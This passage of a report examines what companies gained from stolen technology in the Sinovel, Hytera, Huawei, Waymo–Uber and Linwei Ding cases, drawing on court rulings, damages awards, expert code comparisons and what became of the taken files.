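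AMSC sued Guotong for copyright infringement in Hainan province, arguing more narrowly that Guotong's converters were working inside turbines that contained AMSC's control software. That could be true even if Sinovel had installed all the software itself and Guotong never had a copy. The settlement suggests some sharing, or at least a need for it, because AMSC promised not to sue Sinovel's converter suppliers for using the protocol by which AMSC's controller communicates with other equipment. An onward transfer to Guotong is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish one, and the evidence that source code was transferred is even weaker.

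Sinovel's customers received the compiled program in the turbines they bought. An owner could copy it from a turbine, as AMSC's technicians did in the Gobi, but the copy would not include the source code.

No copy of the source code is known to have reached the public. The licence, agreed seven years after the theft, describes both the source code and the compiled programs as AMSC's trade secrets and forbids Sinovel to disclose them to anyone else without AMSC's written consent.

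## How long can a company build products on stolen technology?

AMSC found its stolen code in a Sinovel turbine about three months after an engineer copied it. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, used stolen technology for much longer. Engineers brought it Motorola's files in 2008, it began selling radios based on them in 2010, and Motorola did not sue until 2017. In August 2025 a US judge ruled that Hytera's newest radios still derived from the stolen material. In November 2026 a jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of conspiring to steal trade secrets after hearing about copying that was more than 20 years old.

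### Hiring Motorola's engineers

Motorola Solutions and Hytera are the two main competitors in the world market for two-way radio systems, which police and other emergency services use. Motorola worked from the late 1980s to the early 2000s on digital mobile radio (DMR), a technology whose common protocols let different brands of radio communicate. In 2004 American regulators announced a move from analogue to digital radios, so Hytera needed a digital product quickly.

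In *Motorola Sols., Inc. v. Hytera Commc'ns Corp* (2024), Judge David Hamilton described how Hytera recruited a Motorola engineer. In June 2007, Hytera's president, Chen Qingzhou, approached G.S. Kok, who worked for Motorola in Malaysia, and offered him 600,000 Hytera shares, later worth about $2.5 million. Two weeks after starting work at Hytera in early 2008, Kok emailed Chen that he was surprised to find no prototype after three years, and asked for experts from Motorola. The trial judge, Charles Norgle, included the email in his findings. The *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which Hytera filed to ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case, reprints those findings and Hamilton's full opinion.

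Two more engineers from Motorola in Malaysia, Y.T. Kok and Sam Chia, soon followed. Kok kept his job at Motorola while secretly on Hytera's payroll. In June 2008 he downloaded more than a hundred documents to answer specific questions from Hytera about problems it hadn't solved. Together, he and Chia took over 10,000 technical documents, and the stolen files included the source code for Motorola's digital radios. Seven engineers in all took material from Motorola.

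### From files to radios

In a July 2008 presentation, Y.T. Kok called Hytera's own code a "monolithic, spaghetti system", meaning that its parts were so tangled together that fixing one bug tended to create new ones. Hytera abandoned it for a structure of separate modules copied from Motorola's.

Hytera's engineers put segments of Motorola's code directly into the new radios and altered others to hide where they came from. They also shared Motorola's technical documents, sometimes replacing its logo with Hytera's and sometimes leaving it on. In 2010 Hytera became the second company to sell DMR radios. By 2014 it had a whole line that worked just like Motorola's.

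Hytera took much longer than Sinovel, but it had to make a whole radio instead of upgrading a working turbine.

Hytera still saved a great deal of money. Norgle found that it spent $12.6 million on research and development before its launch, while Motorola had spent $117.8 million developing the secrets that Hytera took. A financial expert for Motorola estimated the saving at $73.6 million by multiplying the roughly 18,400 months of work Motorola's engineers had needed by $3,992, the monthly cost of a Motorola engineer in China. Hytera's expert said that rewriting the copied code libraries would have taken between 1.7 and 6.4 months, but she based this on the number of lines of code, a method Norgle considered unreliable.

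Motorola's figure is probably a high estimate of what a competent latecomer would have spent. It is based on the assumption that Hytera would have needed at least as long as Motorola, although Hytera could buy a finished Motorola radio and study it. But Hytera had spent three years on the problem without producing a prototype.

### Nine years before a lawsuit

Hytera told the Supreme Court that Motorola could have sued much earlier. It said internal emails show that Motorola strongly suspected from the beginning that Kok's team had taken code and documents, but kept quiet until Hytera had become its main rival. Hytera also said that it learned of the thefts only when it received Motorola's complaint in 2017. This is very hard to believe, because Hytera's president recruited Kok personally.

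The complaint about delay is more plausible, but Motorola may have had suspicions without proof. The radios contained only compiled software. Hytera had also rewritten code to look different and taken extensive steps to destroy evidence, according to a ruling by Norgle quoted in Judge Martha Pacold's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which created a new federal right to sue, may also have affected the timing. Motorola sued in March 2017, ten months after the Act took effect.

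Some of the best evidence emerged only after the suit began. One of the former Motorola engineers had tried to erase a hard drive containing the source code. Hytera recovered the drive and handed over its contents, which Motorola used at trial. But Hamilton found that Hytera had deleted other stolen documents instead of producing them, and had presented fabricated evidence that inflated its research costs.

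### The award and what the judges left of it

After a trial of three and a half months, the jury deliberated for about two hours. On 14 February 2020 it awarded Motorola the full damages the company had been allowed to seek.

| | Jury, 2020 | Norgle's reduced award | Appeal ruling, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | $136.3 million | $136.3 million | To be recalculated for US sales only |
| Trade secrets, compensation | $209.4 million | $135.8 million | $135.8 million |
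| Trade secrets, punitive damages | $418.8 million | $271.6 million | $271.6 million |
| Total | $764.6 million | $543.7 million | $407.4 million plus the new copyright figure |

Norgle reduced the award because the jury had counted the same benefit twice. It had given Motorola both Hytera's profits and the $73.6 million in research costs that Hytera avoided, but Hytera could not have made those profits without doing the research or stealing it. He deducted the research costs and kept punitive damages at twice the compensation.

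Hytera did not contest its liability on appeal, which Hamilton called "the most startling fact" about the case. The argument was about money, and much of it concerned where the copying and sales took place. American copyright law covers foreign sales only if they are directly linked to an infringement in the United States. Motorola argued that the engineers had copied the code from its server in Illinois. But Motorola also kept duplicates on servers abroad, including one in Malaysia, and its own expert admitted that he didn't know which server they had used. Hamilton expected the copyright award to shrink to perhaps a tenth of its size.

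The trade secret award survived. The Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to conduct abroad if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the offence, as Hytera did by promoting the radios at American trade shows. But the Act covers only the period after 11 May 2016. If Hamilton's guess about copyright is right, Hytera can keep roughly $120 million of profit from earlier foreign sales, although the punitive damages are more than twice that.

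Norgle declined to ban the radios, partly because of the difficulties a worldwide ban could cause during the pandemic. He ordered Hytera to pay a royalty of $80.32 on each radio and $378.16 on each repeater, a device that receives and resends signals. The royalty equaled all of Hytera's expected profit. Pacold took over the case when Norgle retired. Hytera made an initial payment of about $49 million only after she held it in contempt and prepared to stop its sales of two-way radios worldwide. The appeals court told her to reconsider whether to impose a permanent ban.

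### The guilty plea

Prosecutors had meanwhile brought a 21-count indictment against Hytera over 15 trade secrets, as JURIST's *DOJ indicts China-based company for conspiring to steal Motorola trade secrets* (2022) reports. They also charged seven of its employees. One of them, G.S. Kok, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy to steal trade secrets and agreed to cooperate. The other six are wanted, and the charges against them remain unproven.

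Hytera pleaded guilty to the same crime in January 2025. Its plea agreement capped the fine at $60 million, although the government calculated a sentencing guidelines range of $453.78 million to $907.56 million, according to Critical Comms' *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola*. In March 2026 Judge John Tharp fined Hytera $50 million and put it on probation for five years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois' *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). He found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits, but Hytera owed no further restitution because its payments in the civil case already covered the loss.

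### How experts trace copied code

Someone who buys a radio can extract the compiled program and watch how it behaves. An odd bug that also appears in another company's radio is a good reason for suspicion. But compiling normally removes the comments and many of the names that programmers use, and two independently written programs that follow the same standard will behave alike in many ways. A lawsuit removes much of this difficulty because the court can order the defendant to hand over its source code, which experts can then compare with the plaintiff's, file by file.

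They look for similarities that the program's function doesn't explain. In Hytera's code, minor errors appeared in the same places as in Motorola's. Two teams might well write similar instructions for connecting a call, since there may be only a few good ways to do it, but they are very unlikely to make the same errors in the same places.

Disguised copying takes more work to find. Pacold described several methods that Stephen Wicker, an expert for Motorola, identified in Hytera's code:

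- Renaming: Hytera took Motorola's entire control protocol, XCMP, and called it HRCP. In the code for a timer, someone seemed to have used find-and-replace to swap one set of names for another.
- Flattening: programmers turned complex data structures into simpler ones that did the same job. In one case they just moved code from a separate header file into the main file.
- Deleting the revision history, the record of past changes. This removes many lines without affecting what the program does.

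Such changes make line counts a poor measure of independence. Hytera emphasised that it had removed more than 500,000 of 1.3 million lines of code for its newest radios, the H-Series, and added more than 300,000. Some of the new code was real engineering, but a program can lose many lines and still have the same design.

Experts also trace a program's origins through its older versions. Hytera's consultant, Cameron McDonald, agreed with an expert for Motorola that the H-Series code had a "common ancestor" with the code in the PDC760, one of the radios covered by the 2020 verdict. This seems stronger evidence than Wicker's comparisons because the two sides agreed on it.

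### Hytera's clean room

A company accused of copying can try to use a clean room to write a replacement that isn't derived from the old program. One team examines the old program and describes what it does. Another team, with no access to the old code, writes a new program from the description. Hytera began redesigning its radios within weeks of the verdict and launched the H-Series in October 2021, telling customers that it had rebuilt the product from scratch using this method.

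Hytera had actually started from its existing code. Only one of its five teams worked in isolation, and that team wrote only the parts that Hytera could neither delete nor replace with ready-made software. Engineers who had worked on the old radios helped write that team's instructions. Andy Grimmett, one of the two experts who chose what to remove, had testified at the trial that none of Motorola's information was secret. He later acknowledged that the starting code was "not clean". An early planning spreadsheet listed eight of the stolen secrets, including the overall architecture, as needing no rewriting, although Hytera said the spreadsheet didn't reflect what happened later in the project.

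In August 2025 Pacold held that the H-Series was substantially like the earlier radios and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. She had to reconcile this with a 1984 decision in which the same appeals court overturned an order against new printing inks because the trial judge had relied on their similarity to the owner's. Most of the formula in that case was public and only the exact proportions were secret, so similar inks could have come from public knowledge. Pacold reasoned that similarity counts for more when the secrets are as broad as Motorola's, which included individual modules, the architecture and the source code as a whole.

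She wrote that even where Hytera had found new solutions, it had relied on Motorola's secrets to know which problems needed solving. Taken literally, this reasoning could extend to almost anything the same engineers later designed, and Wicker himself accepted that the starting code was "light years away" from Hytera's original copy. But Hytera could have avoided the problem by starting again from scratch. None of its witnesses testified that this was technically impossible, and it chose the quicker route for business reasons.

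### The Huawei verdict

On 24 November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts in a trial with no individual defendants. The trial lasted three months, according to AFP's *US Jury Convicts China Tech Giant Huawei of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Frank's *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (2026) reports that the verdict also covered three affiliates.

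The jury found Huawei guilty of a single charge of conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) added that charge under § 1832, not as economic espionage. Most of the convictions were for other crimes, including bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations connected with business in countries such as Iran.

Prosecutors said that Huawei had sold internet routers containing source code copied from Cisco, and that a Huawei worker had taken the arm of a phone-testing robot from a T-Mobile laboratory to be photographed and measured. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, also mention someone working for Huawei who slipped into a competitor's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph the circuits in a networking device. The jury found Huawei guilty of conspiracy, but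 the verdict does not show which of these accounts the jury believed.

Insiders seem to have mattered much less here than at Hytera. The trade show photographer was an outsider. The person who took the robot arm worked for Huawei, not T-Mobile, and would count as an insider only if T-Mobile had given them access to the laboratory. Accounts of the verdict do not make clear how Huawei got Cisco's code.

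The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, which prosecutors had used to portray theft from competitors as part of how the company operated. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, called the acquittals a vindication and said the company would appeal against the convictions. He argued that prosecutors had presented isolated wrongdoing by a few of more than 200,000 employees as a grand conspiracy, and that much of the supposedly stolen material was already public.

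That could be a good answer to some of the allegations, but it doesn't fit Cisco's source code well. Heberlig acknowledged that lines of it had turned up in Huawei's software more than two decades ago. He said Huawei had responded by recalling the routers it had sold in the United States and offering Cisco routers in their place. The court is due to sentence Huawei in September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars.

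### What the companies gained, and where the technology went

Hytera earned $734.1 million in revenue from the radios covered by the 2020 verdict. It also gained an early place in the market and, according to Motorola's expert, money to buy other companies. It has had to pay damages, royalties and a fine that together probably exceed its profit on those radios, but not until about a decade after the first sales.

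Hytera also did some work of its own. It said it was the first to sell a DMR radio with a colour screen, made a model safe to use around explosives, and had a better dealer network. Hamilton listed these claims without endorsing them. But the theft had let Hytera skip the hardest part of the work. Its radios would not run without Motorola's code, and Norgle found in January 2021 that Hytera, after more than a decade of sales, had still not developed a comparable radio without the stolen secrets.

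Huawei's gain is much harder to estimate. It copied some of Cisco's code into a product, but it says it has paid billions of dollars in licence fees, three-quarters of them to American companies. Reports of the verdict do not establish that it built anything from its measurements of T-Mobile's robot.

Neither Motorola's nor Cisco's source code is known to have been published. Customers who bought the radios received compiled software. Hytera's licence under the royalty order forbids it to publish Motorola's secrets or pass the licence to anyone else. Motorola's code could have left Hytera through a court case in China. In June 2022 Hytera secretly asked judges in Shenzhen to declare the H-Series free of Motorola's secrets, and Motorola did not hear of the case until November 2023. Pacold ordered Hytera to withdraw the case and anything it had produced there, but her ruling does not establish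 whether those files included Motorola's code.

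## What did Uber gain from the Waymo files?

Uber probably gained little from the files that Anthony Levandowski took from Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, and may never have received them. He has admitted taking thousands of files, but Waymo never proved that they reached Uber. In 2017 a judge found signs that information from them had got into Uber's designs. An independent expert later found fault with Uber's software, although nothing connects that finding to the files. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 and had never run a driverless taxi service.

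### From Google to Uber

Levandowski was a star engineer on Google's self-driving project, Chauffeur, which became Waymo in December 2016. In the summer of 2015 he told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that it would be nice to start a self-driving company. He added that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind the project's LiDAR, a sensor that maps nearby objects in three dimensions by bouncing laser beams off them.

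Judge William Alsup described what happened next in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017), a ruling on Waymo's request for an injunction. Waymo kept its hardware designs on a password-protected server that staff could reach only with a particular program. On 3 December 2015 Levandowski searched the company's internal website for login instructions. On 11 December he installed the program on his work laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files, totaling 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes on LiDAR. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. He then wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. In January he exported six more documents from Google Drive to a personal device.

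On 5 January 2016 Levandowski told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's LiDAR at a new company. Uber was already negotiating with him, and a week later its executives were emailing about a list of milestones for the new company. One wrote that the list set a high bar, but that Levandowski was also asking for a lot of money. He founded Otto on 15 January and resigned from Google without notice on 27 January. In August Uber bought Otto for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving programme.

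Uber expected a lawsuit. By March it had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to examine Levandowski's files and devices, and in April the two sides agreed in writing to a joint defence. Alsup concluded that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had kept Waymo's files.

### How Waymo found out

Waymo became suspicious in the summer of 2016, when several employees left abruptly to join Levandowski. Around October a Google security engineer, Gary Brown, discovered the downloads. He also found that two other employees had exported a total of eight documents shortly before leaving for Otto. One of them, Sameer Kshirsagar, later swore that he had exported his five for his work at Waymo and taken no copies with him.

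The first evidence that Uber had anything from the downloaded files came by accident on 13 December, when someone at Gorilla Circuits, which made LiDAR components for Waymo, sent a Waymo employee an email with the subject line "OTTO FILES". The email had drawings of a circuit board for Uber attached. In *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017), Waymo wrote that the board bore a "striking resemblance" to its own.

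Waymo then asked Nevada officials for any documents Otto had given them. One described an "in-house custom built" LiDAR with 64 lasers. Waymo received it on 9 February 2017 and sued two weeks later.

Uber complained that Waymo should have sued as soon as it discovered the downloads. Alsup pointed out that Uber was also arguing that Waymo still had no evidence that anyone had used the files, so Uber could hardly blame Waymo for waiting for evidence before suing.

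Waymo was lucky that it and Uber shared a supplier, much as AMSC was lucky to have technicians on a Sinovel turbine. Without the email, Waymo would have known that a former employee had taken its designs but would have had much less reason to think they had influenced Uber's own.

### Did Levandowski take the files?

No one seriously disputes any longer that Levandowski took files from Google. Uber did not deny it in 2017, when Levandowski was refusing to answer most questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Two years later Dara Khosrowshahi, Travis Kalanick's successor as Uber's chief executive, said "it sure looked like" Levandowski had taken information from Google (Newcomer and Chang, 2019, *Uber CEO Says It ‘Sure Looked Like’ Levandowski Took Google’s Files*). Levandowski admitted in 2020 that he had downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving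 car project as he prepared to leave.

### Did the files reach Uber?

Uber always denied that it had received the files. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber told the court there was no evidence that any of the 14,000 files had ever reached its servers. In July 2017, a spokesperson quoted by Marinova (2017) said that Waymo had found "zero evidence" of the files coming to Uber.

Keyword searches of Uber's servers had found none of the files, but Alsup gave this little weight. The two sides were still arguing about whether the searches were adequate, and Waymo said that Uber admitted it had never searched Levandowski's personal laptops. Uber's lawyers also conceded that nothing had prevented him from consulting the files while he worked for the company. He could have looked at a drawing at home and then told a colleague where to put a component, without any file reaching an Uber computer.

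Uber could find no document that restricted Levandowski's part in its LiDAR designs. Its account of developing the technology independently barely mentioned him, even though the company had paid so much for him to lead the programme, and Alsup found this very hard to believe.

Waymo wanted Alsup to infer from Levandowski's silence that he had brought copies to Uber. Alsup refused, partly because Waymo had insisted on a quick hearing and knew that the evidence would be incomplete. According to Courthouse News, the case ended without Waymo proving that the missing information had reached Uber.

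### Did Uber use them?

The best evidence that Uber gained from the files is a comparison of two LiDAR devices, Uber's Fuji and Waymo's Grizzly Bear 3. Alsup found two features in the arrangement of their circuit boards and laser diodes that seemed to match. The public version of his ruling leaves out the technical details, but the first feature concerned the placement of the diodes. An Uber engineer testified that the choice had not mattered much even in Waymo's device and "was easy to type". Alsup did not find this credible. He knew of no other LiDAR with the second feature, and Uber had produced no technical literature that described it.

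Judge William Alsup concluded that at least some information from the files, "if not the files themselves", had seeped into Uber's work. Several of Waymo's former engineers were at Uber by then, so a feature that matched Waymo's could have come from someone's memory. That might still be misappropriation, but it would not mean anyone had opened a stolen file.

The finding was also provisional. Waymo only had to raise serious questions at this stage, a lower standard than it would have faced at trial. And much of the rest of its case was weak:

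- It claimed 121 trade secrets, some of them so broad that Alsup described one as "Optics 101".
- Its expert witness predicted that Uber's device would send and receive light through a single shared lens, as Waymo's patents described. Fuji did not.
- It switched its patent claims to an earlier Uber design called Spider, which Uber had abandoned in October 2016 before it had a working prototype. By July 2017 Waymo had dropped three of its four patent claims.

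Alsup therefore let Uber continue developing Fuji. He ordered the company to keep Levandowski away from LiDAR, do everything in its power to make him return the files by 31 May, and account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them. Uber fired Levandowski that month for failing to cooperate with its internal investigation.

In a later ruling in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, Alsup struck out another claimed secret, number 96. Eight were left when the trial began on 5 February 2018. Waymo would have had to prove its case on each secret separately, including that Uber had unjustly profited from it. The companies settled on the fifth day, before the jury decided any of this.

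### The settlement and the software expert

Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation used for the deal. Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Fortune (2018) noted that the inclusion of software was surprising because the lawsuit had been only about hardware secrets.

A payment of that size suggests Uber saw a serious risk of losing, but it is not an admission. Uber had other reasons to settle, including its plans to go public and an embarrassing trial in which Kalanick had already testified. Khosrowshahi said on the day of the settlement that Uber did not believe any trade secrets had made their way from Waymo to Uber.

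Under the settlement, the two companies also jointly hired an independent expert to examine Uber's software. Uber reported the results to investors in three stages.

| When | What Uber disclosed |
|---|---|
| Spring 2019, before its shares were listed | The expert had provisionally found some functions of the software problematic and others not |
| November 2019 | The adverse findings on certain functions were final, and Uber might have to pay for a licence or redesign the software |
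| Early 2020 | Uber had changed the design, and the expert had approved the new version as free of misappropriated Waymo secrets |

9to5Google (2019) quoted the November filing, and Uber reported the outcome in its annual report for 2019 (*Form 10-K*). Waymo said the findings "further confirm" that Uber had misappropriated its software, according to Engadget's *Uber may have to pay Waymo or redesign its self-driving software* (2019). NDTV reported that Uber declined to give details beyond its filing.

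This is better evidence of use than anything Waymo had in 2017. The expert was not working for Waymo alone and had examined Uber's software, and Uber chose to change it. Uber was probably using something of Waymo's.

But it is unclear what that was or how Uber got it. Waymo described the 14,000 files as designs for its hardware, while the expert was reviewing software. Engadget corrected its story to say that the disclosure was unrelated to the case against Levandowski. The problematic functions may have come from other files, or from what former Waymo engineers remembered. Uber had warned investors that a redesign could take substantial time and resources, yet it reported the approved changes just a few months after the findings became final, so the affected functions may have been a fairly small part of the program.

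### Did it help?

Waymo argued that the information would save Uber from expensive mistakes. One of the eight secrets was a "negative" trade secret, knowledge of which approaches don't work, which Waymo said it had spent $50 million learning, according to Courthouse News. An engineer who knows which designs failed can skip them without copying anything into the finished device, so this benefit is particularly hard to detect. Alsup made a similar point about the files in general, saying that if Levandowski consulted them, Uber could attribute any sudden progress to his brilliance.

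Uber maintained that it had developed its LiDAR independently and so had gained nothing. Its results offer some support for the claim that it gained nothing. In April 2019, when it was spending $457 million a year on research into self-driving and other new technology, Uber admitted that it had fallen behind competitors, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). It expected to rely on human drivers for the foreseeable future. The previous summer, it had closed its self-driving truck business, Otto's original project.

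In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and to buy $400 million of Aurora's shares. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led the Google project that Levandowski left.

Uber might have been even further behind without Waymo's information, and there is no way to test this. But the files would probably have been less useful to Uber than AMSC's code was to Sinovel. Sinovel had finished turbines that needed one upgrade, while Uber was still trying to build a car that could drive itself, and a better sensor would have solved only part of that problem. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, federal investigators concluded that its software had serious flaws. Uber also had little time to benefit from Levandowski's help, because he ran the programme for only about eight months before he had to stop working on LiDAR.

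Whatever Uber gained from the files, it almost certainly lost money overall. It gave Waymo shares, and it had bought Otto largely to get Levandowski, whom it soon had to fire. It had also promised to protect him against claims by Google. In a separate contract dispute, an arbitration panel found that Levandowski and a colleague had wrongly recruited Google staff for Otto, and that Levandowski owed Google $179 million. Under a settlement negotiated in 2022, Uber agreed to pay a substantial part of what Google would receive.

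### One document out of thousands

Alsup had referred the matter to federal prosecutors during the civil suit. In August 2019 a grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one count a year later, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. Alsup also heard the criminal case. He sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

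The document in Levandowski's plea was "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", a spreadsheet that tracked the project's goals, measurements and weekly progress. He admitted that it was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it about a month after he left Google. A rival could have learned from it how the project was going, but not how to build a LiDAR.

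This spreadsheet was also not one of the 14,000 files. Levandowski took it from Google Drive, while the mass download came from the design server. His admission about intent is not an admission that he gave the spreadsheet to Uber, and the crime does not require that he did.

The dismissal of the other 32 counts means only that no jury considered them. Each count concerned a single document, so even a conviction on all 33 would have covered a tiny fraction of the files. Prosecutors told the court about the wider download, and Alsup called the case "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He was describing the scale of the taking, and the sentence he imposed did not depend on what Uber had done with the material. The agreed estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, well under 1% of the civil settlement.

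Alsup had postponed the prison term because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski on 20 January 2021, before he had served any of it. The pardon did not change the facts Levandowski had admitted, but it left little chance that a criminal court would ever establish what happened to the other files.

### Have any of the files become public?

None of the files is known to have been published. Both companies wanted the technical material kept secret, and the courts largely agreed. The public version of Alsup's 2017 ruling redacts descriptions of the matching features, and he issued the later ruling on the trade secrets under seal. Only the title and a general description of the spreadsheet in the plea are public.

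Waymo feared that its secrets could become public unintentionally. Companies that want to put self-driving cars on the road have to give regulators technical information, and Alsup accepted that Uber might reveal Waymo's secrets this way. Waymo had shown that the risk was real when it obtained Otto's Nevada document through a public records request. The document gave the number of lasers in Otto's device and how fast they fired, but didn't explain how to build the device.

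## What became of the Google AI files Linwei Ding copied?

The files Linwei Ding copied from Google probably never left his own accounts and computers. Ding, a software engineer, uploaded about 14,000 pages on the company's AI data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while he was looking for work in China and planning a company there. Prosecutors had his devices, his accounts and many of his messages, but they offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, and no one is known to have published them. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, and both sides are appealing.

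### What the files described

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once because the models are far too big for one. Google buys graphics processing units (GPUs) and also designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, and he was also authorised to see confidential material about the hardware.

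In the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice sorted the trade secrets into seven categories, which cover three kinds of technology:

- TPUs: the internal specifications of the chip's main components, the design and performance of the machines built around it, and the design of the software that shares out work among thousands of chips.
- GPUs: the custom machines in which Google houses and connects the chips it buys, and the design of the software that coordinates them.
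- The SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines: the specifications of a chip Google designed for it, and the design of its software.

Someone with Ding's files could learn how Google builds the data centres that train Gemini, its main AI model, but would still need the chips, the engineers and a model. The files included no model weights, and even the software categories consisted of design documents, not programs.

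### Counting the files

Published figures for the theft vary widely because they count different things. The original charges in 2024 mentioned more than 500 files, and the later indictment more than 1,000, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) explains. The government's full count was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. (One report of the opening statements gives 14,000 "files", which is almost certainly a slip for pages.)

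Prosecutors did not claim that all of this was secret. At trial they relied on 105 documents. The Wire China reports that 2,425 of the pages, about a sixth of the total, allegedly contained trade secrets. That figure must be the source of the "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which of the 105 documents they considered stolen trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They convicted Ding on all seven categories, which implies that they found at least one trade secret in each, but not necessarily that they considered all 105 documents trade secrets.

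### From Google's network to a laptop

Ding opened documents on Google's internal website, copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He uploaded the first 129 PDFs on 21 May 2022, the same month he discussed a job by video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600, including 55 of the alleged trade secrets. He stopped uploading on 2 May 2023.

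Google monitored uploads, but its software looked for details such as the author's name and the folder a document came from. A member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting removed those details. Google also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so a few hundred PDFs of notes were easy to miss.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator on a video call that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He was in China at the time, raising money for his own company. He signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy of Google's information, and the investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

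According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the trade secrets from the cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He must therefore have done this after signing the statement, which makes it very hard to attribute to carelessness.

Google learned what was going on only because an unidentified person told it that Ding had presented a start-up at a conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour of the tip on 28 December. He came to the office the next morning on a guest badge and deleted the PDFs from his work laptop before Google locked it. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A week later they searched both cloud accounts and found more than 1,000 confidential files still there.

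Google's security system was meant to raise an alert if an employee's badge and computer were in different places. At Ding's request, his intern swiped his badge on three days when he was in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

### Did anyone else receive the files?

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged trade secrets, or even that he opened the notes after uploading them. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

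The lack of evidence that Ding shared the PDFs means more than it would if investigators had only seized a laptop, because Google's logs showed him sharing something else. In August 2023, MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups, asked him for a product demonstration. He uploaded a video from his work computer and made it viewable to anyone with the link. The logs recorded a MiraclePlus executive opening it three days later. If he had shared the PDFs the same way, there would probably be a similar record.

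The video comes closer than anything else in the case to passing the material on to others. Prosecutors alleged that in it Ding explained technology that Google had built. But he made it after the period covered by the charges, and the jury did not have to decide whether it disclosed a trade secret. No one outside MiraclePlus is known to have had the link.

Ding could also have passed on a good deal of what he knew in conversation, without sharing any files. In August 2022 Yuan Ye, Rongshu's chairman, asked him to tell the company's software group about an internal Google library. Ding replied that it would be better to talk when he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding said that the documents were restricted but that knowledge was not, once someone had left the job. Ding still worked at Google at the time. He was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, but there is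 no evidence that he gave the talk.

The case belongs under "recovered or never used", mainly because the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found that Ding never used the documents to build a product. Ding's lawyers cited the finding in their sentencing memo, which MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises. The finding doesn't rule out that investigators missed a copy or that Ding helped others from memory.

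### What Ding told investors

Ding presented himself as someone who could rebuild Google's system. Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, at about $14,000 a month. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training large language models and sought $5–8 million. They met three well-known investment firms in April 2023, and all three declined. Ding left Rongshu that month and applied to MiraclePlus with his own company, Zhisuan.

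At MiraclePlus's conference in November 2023, Ding said on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. A few days later, he circulated a company document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to China.

Some of this was exaggeration. Ding was a mid-level engineer, but an earlier pitch described him as leading the development of Google's accelerator. Prosecutors also alleged that he used an email account he had set up himself to give MiraclePlus a fake reference from a Google vice president he had never met, and that he then downloaded a voice changer before a scheduled phone call. His pitches are therefore weak evidence of what he could do, although they do indicate what he wanted investors to believe.

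Prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents whenever investors asked for more technical detail. This would explain the timing of the uploads, but it doesn't show that investors saw the documents. Sinovation Ventures, one of the three firms, turned the project down because the presentation left out many technical points and didn't explain in enough depth how the system would work, which would be surprising if Ding had been showing investors Google's design documents.

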